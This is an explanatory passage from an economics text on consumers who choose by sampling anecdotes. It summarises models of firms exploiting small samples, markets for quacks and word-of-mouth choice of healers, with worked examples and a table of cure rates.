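All these results concern a single game that players face repeatedly. Stahl thought that smart players might do better if the game kept changing, although dumb players could keep up if they had a separate fixed response for each game. Monte, Robalino and Robson (2012), in *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"*, find that when situations keep changing in new ways, players who can attribute beliefs and desires to others have a clear advantage over less sophisticated ones. This is a serious problem for samplers who learn from real trials, because they have to try every action again in each new game, while a player who understands her opponent's aims may predict his choice at once.

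### Firms that profit from small samples

Samplers in a market may face firms that understand how they choose. *Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2005) models a market where each firm offers a service with many parts, such as a bank account with dozens of fees. Every part creates a surplus of 1, which the firm divides between itself and the customer. A customer looks at one randomly chosen part of each firm's service, picks the firm that looks best, and then uses the whole service.

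If customers could compare whole services, competition would give them the entire surplus. But when they sample only one part of each service, a firm can attract more of them for the same average generosity by making some parts generous and others poor. Suppose two rivals each give customers a share of the surplus that is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the parts. A third firm that gives customers half the surplus on every part beats both rivals a quarter of the time and earns 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If it instead gives away all the surplus on half the parts and none on the rest, it is just as generous on average, but it attracts half the customers and earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

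In the symmetric equilibrium, customers get half the surplus on average, however many firms there are. As the number of firms grows, the terms become more uneven, and each firm approaches the extreme of giving customers all the surplus on half the parts and none on the other half. A single customer who studied every fee would gain nothing, because all the firms offer the same average surplus.

A VNM-rational customer who knew the firms' strategies would do better than a sampler if both had a good alternative to the market. Suppose every customer knows that staying out is worth 0.8. With three or more firms, each firm chooses the extreme terms, and a sampler enters the market if she draws a 1 from any of them. With five firms, she enters 97% of the time and her average payoff is about 0.51, while the VNM-rational customer stays out and gets 0.8. Larger samples (higher K) reduce the sampler's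 loss but don't remove it. Even if staying out were worth 1, a large number of firms could attract nearly all samplers and keep 1/(K + 1) of the surplus, which is half when K = 1 and a seventh when K = 6.

Spiegler argues that treating these customers as rational but poorly informed, as a standard model could, does not reproduce the results. A rational customer would realise that firms choose their terms with her sampling in mind, and would not take one good fee as proof of a good bank.

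*The market for quacks* (Spiegler, 2006) models a market in which patients are equally likely to recover with or without treatment. Rational patients would buy no treatment, but patients who rely on anecdotes do buy it and end up worse off. Adding a few more quacks can increase the harm, but when there are many, competition lowers prices.

When healers differ in skill, having many of them can be worse. Szech (2011), in *Welfare in Markets where Consumers Rely on Word of Mouth*, assumes that each patient hears from one former patient of every healer and goes to the cheapest healer whose patient recovered. In one equilibrium, better healers charge more, so the patient ends up with the worst of those recommended to her. If healers' cure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can calculate how many patients recover:

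| Number of healers | Share of patients cured |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 13% |

With ten healers, patients would do better to ignore the anecdotes and the prices and pick one at random, which would cure 50% of them. With a hundred healers, there is nearly always at least one bad, cheap healer who has cured someone by luck.

A seller can also influence which anecdotes buyers treat as evidence. In *Wasonian Persuasion* (Eliaz and Rubinstein 2025), a drug company might tell patients that nobody recovers without its drug. Suppose each patient checks this claim by looking at one past patient, and buys the drug only if that person went without it and stayed ill. If half of untreated patients recover and a share b of patients buy the drug, the stable share satisfies b = (1 − b)/2, so a third of patients buy the drug regardless of its success rate.
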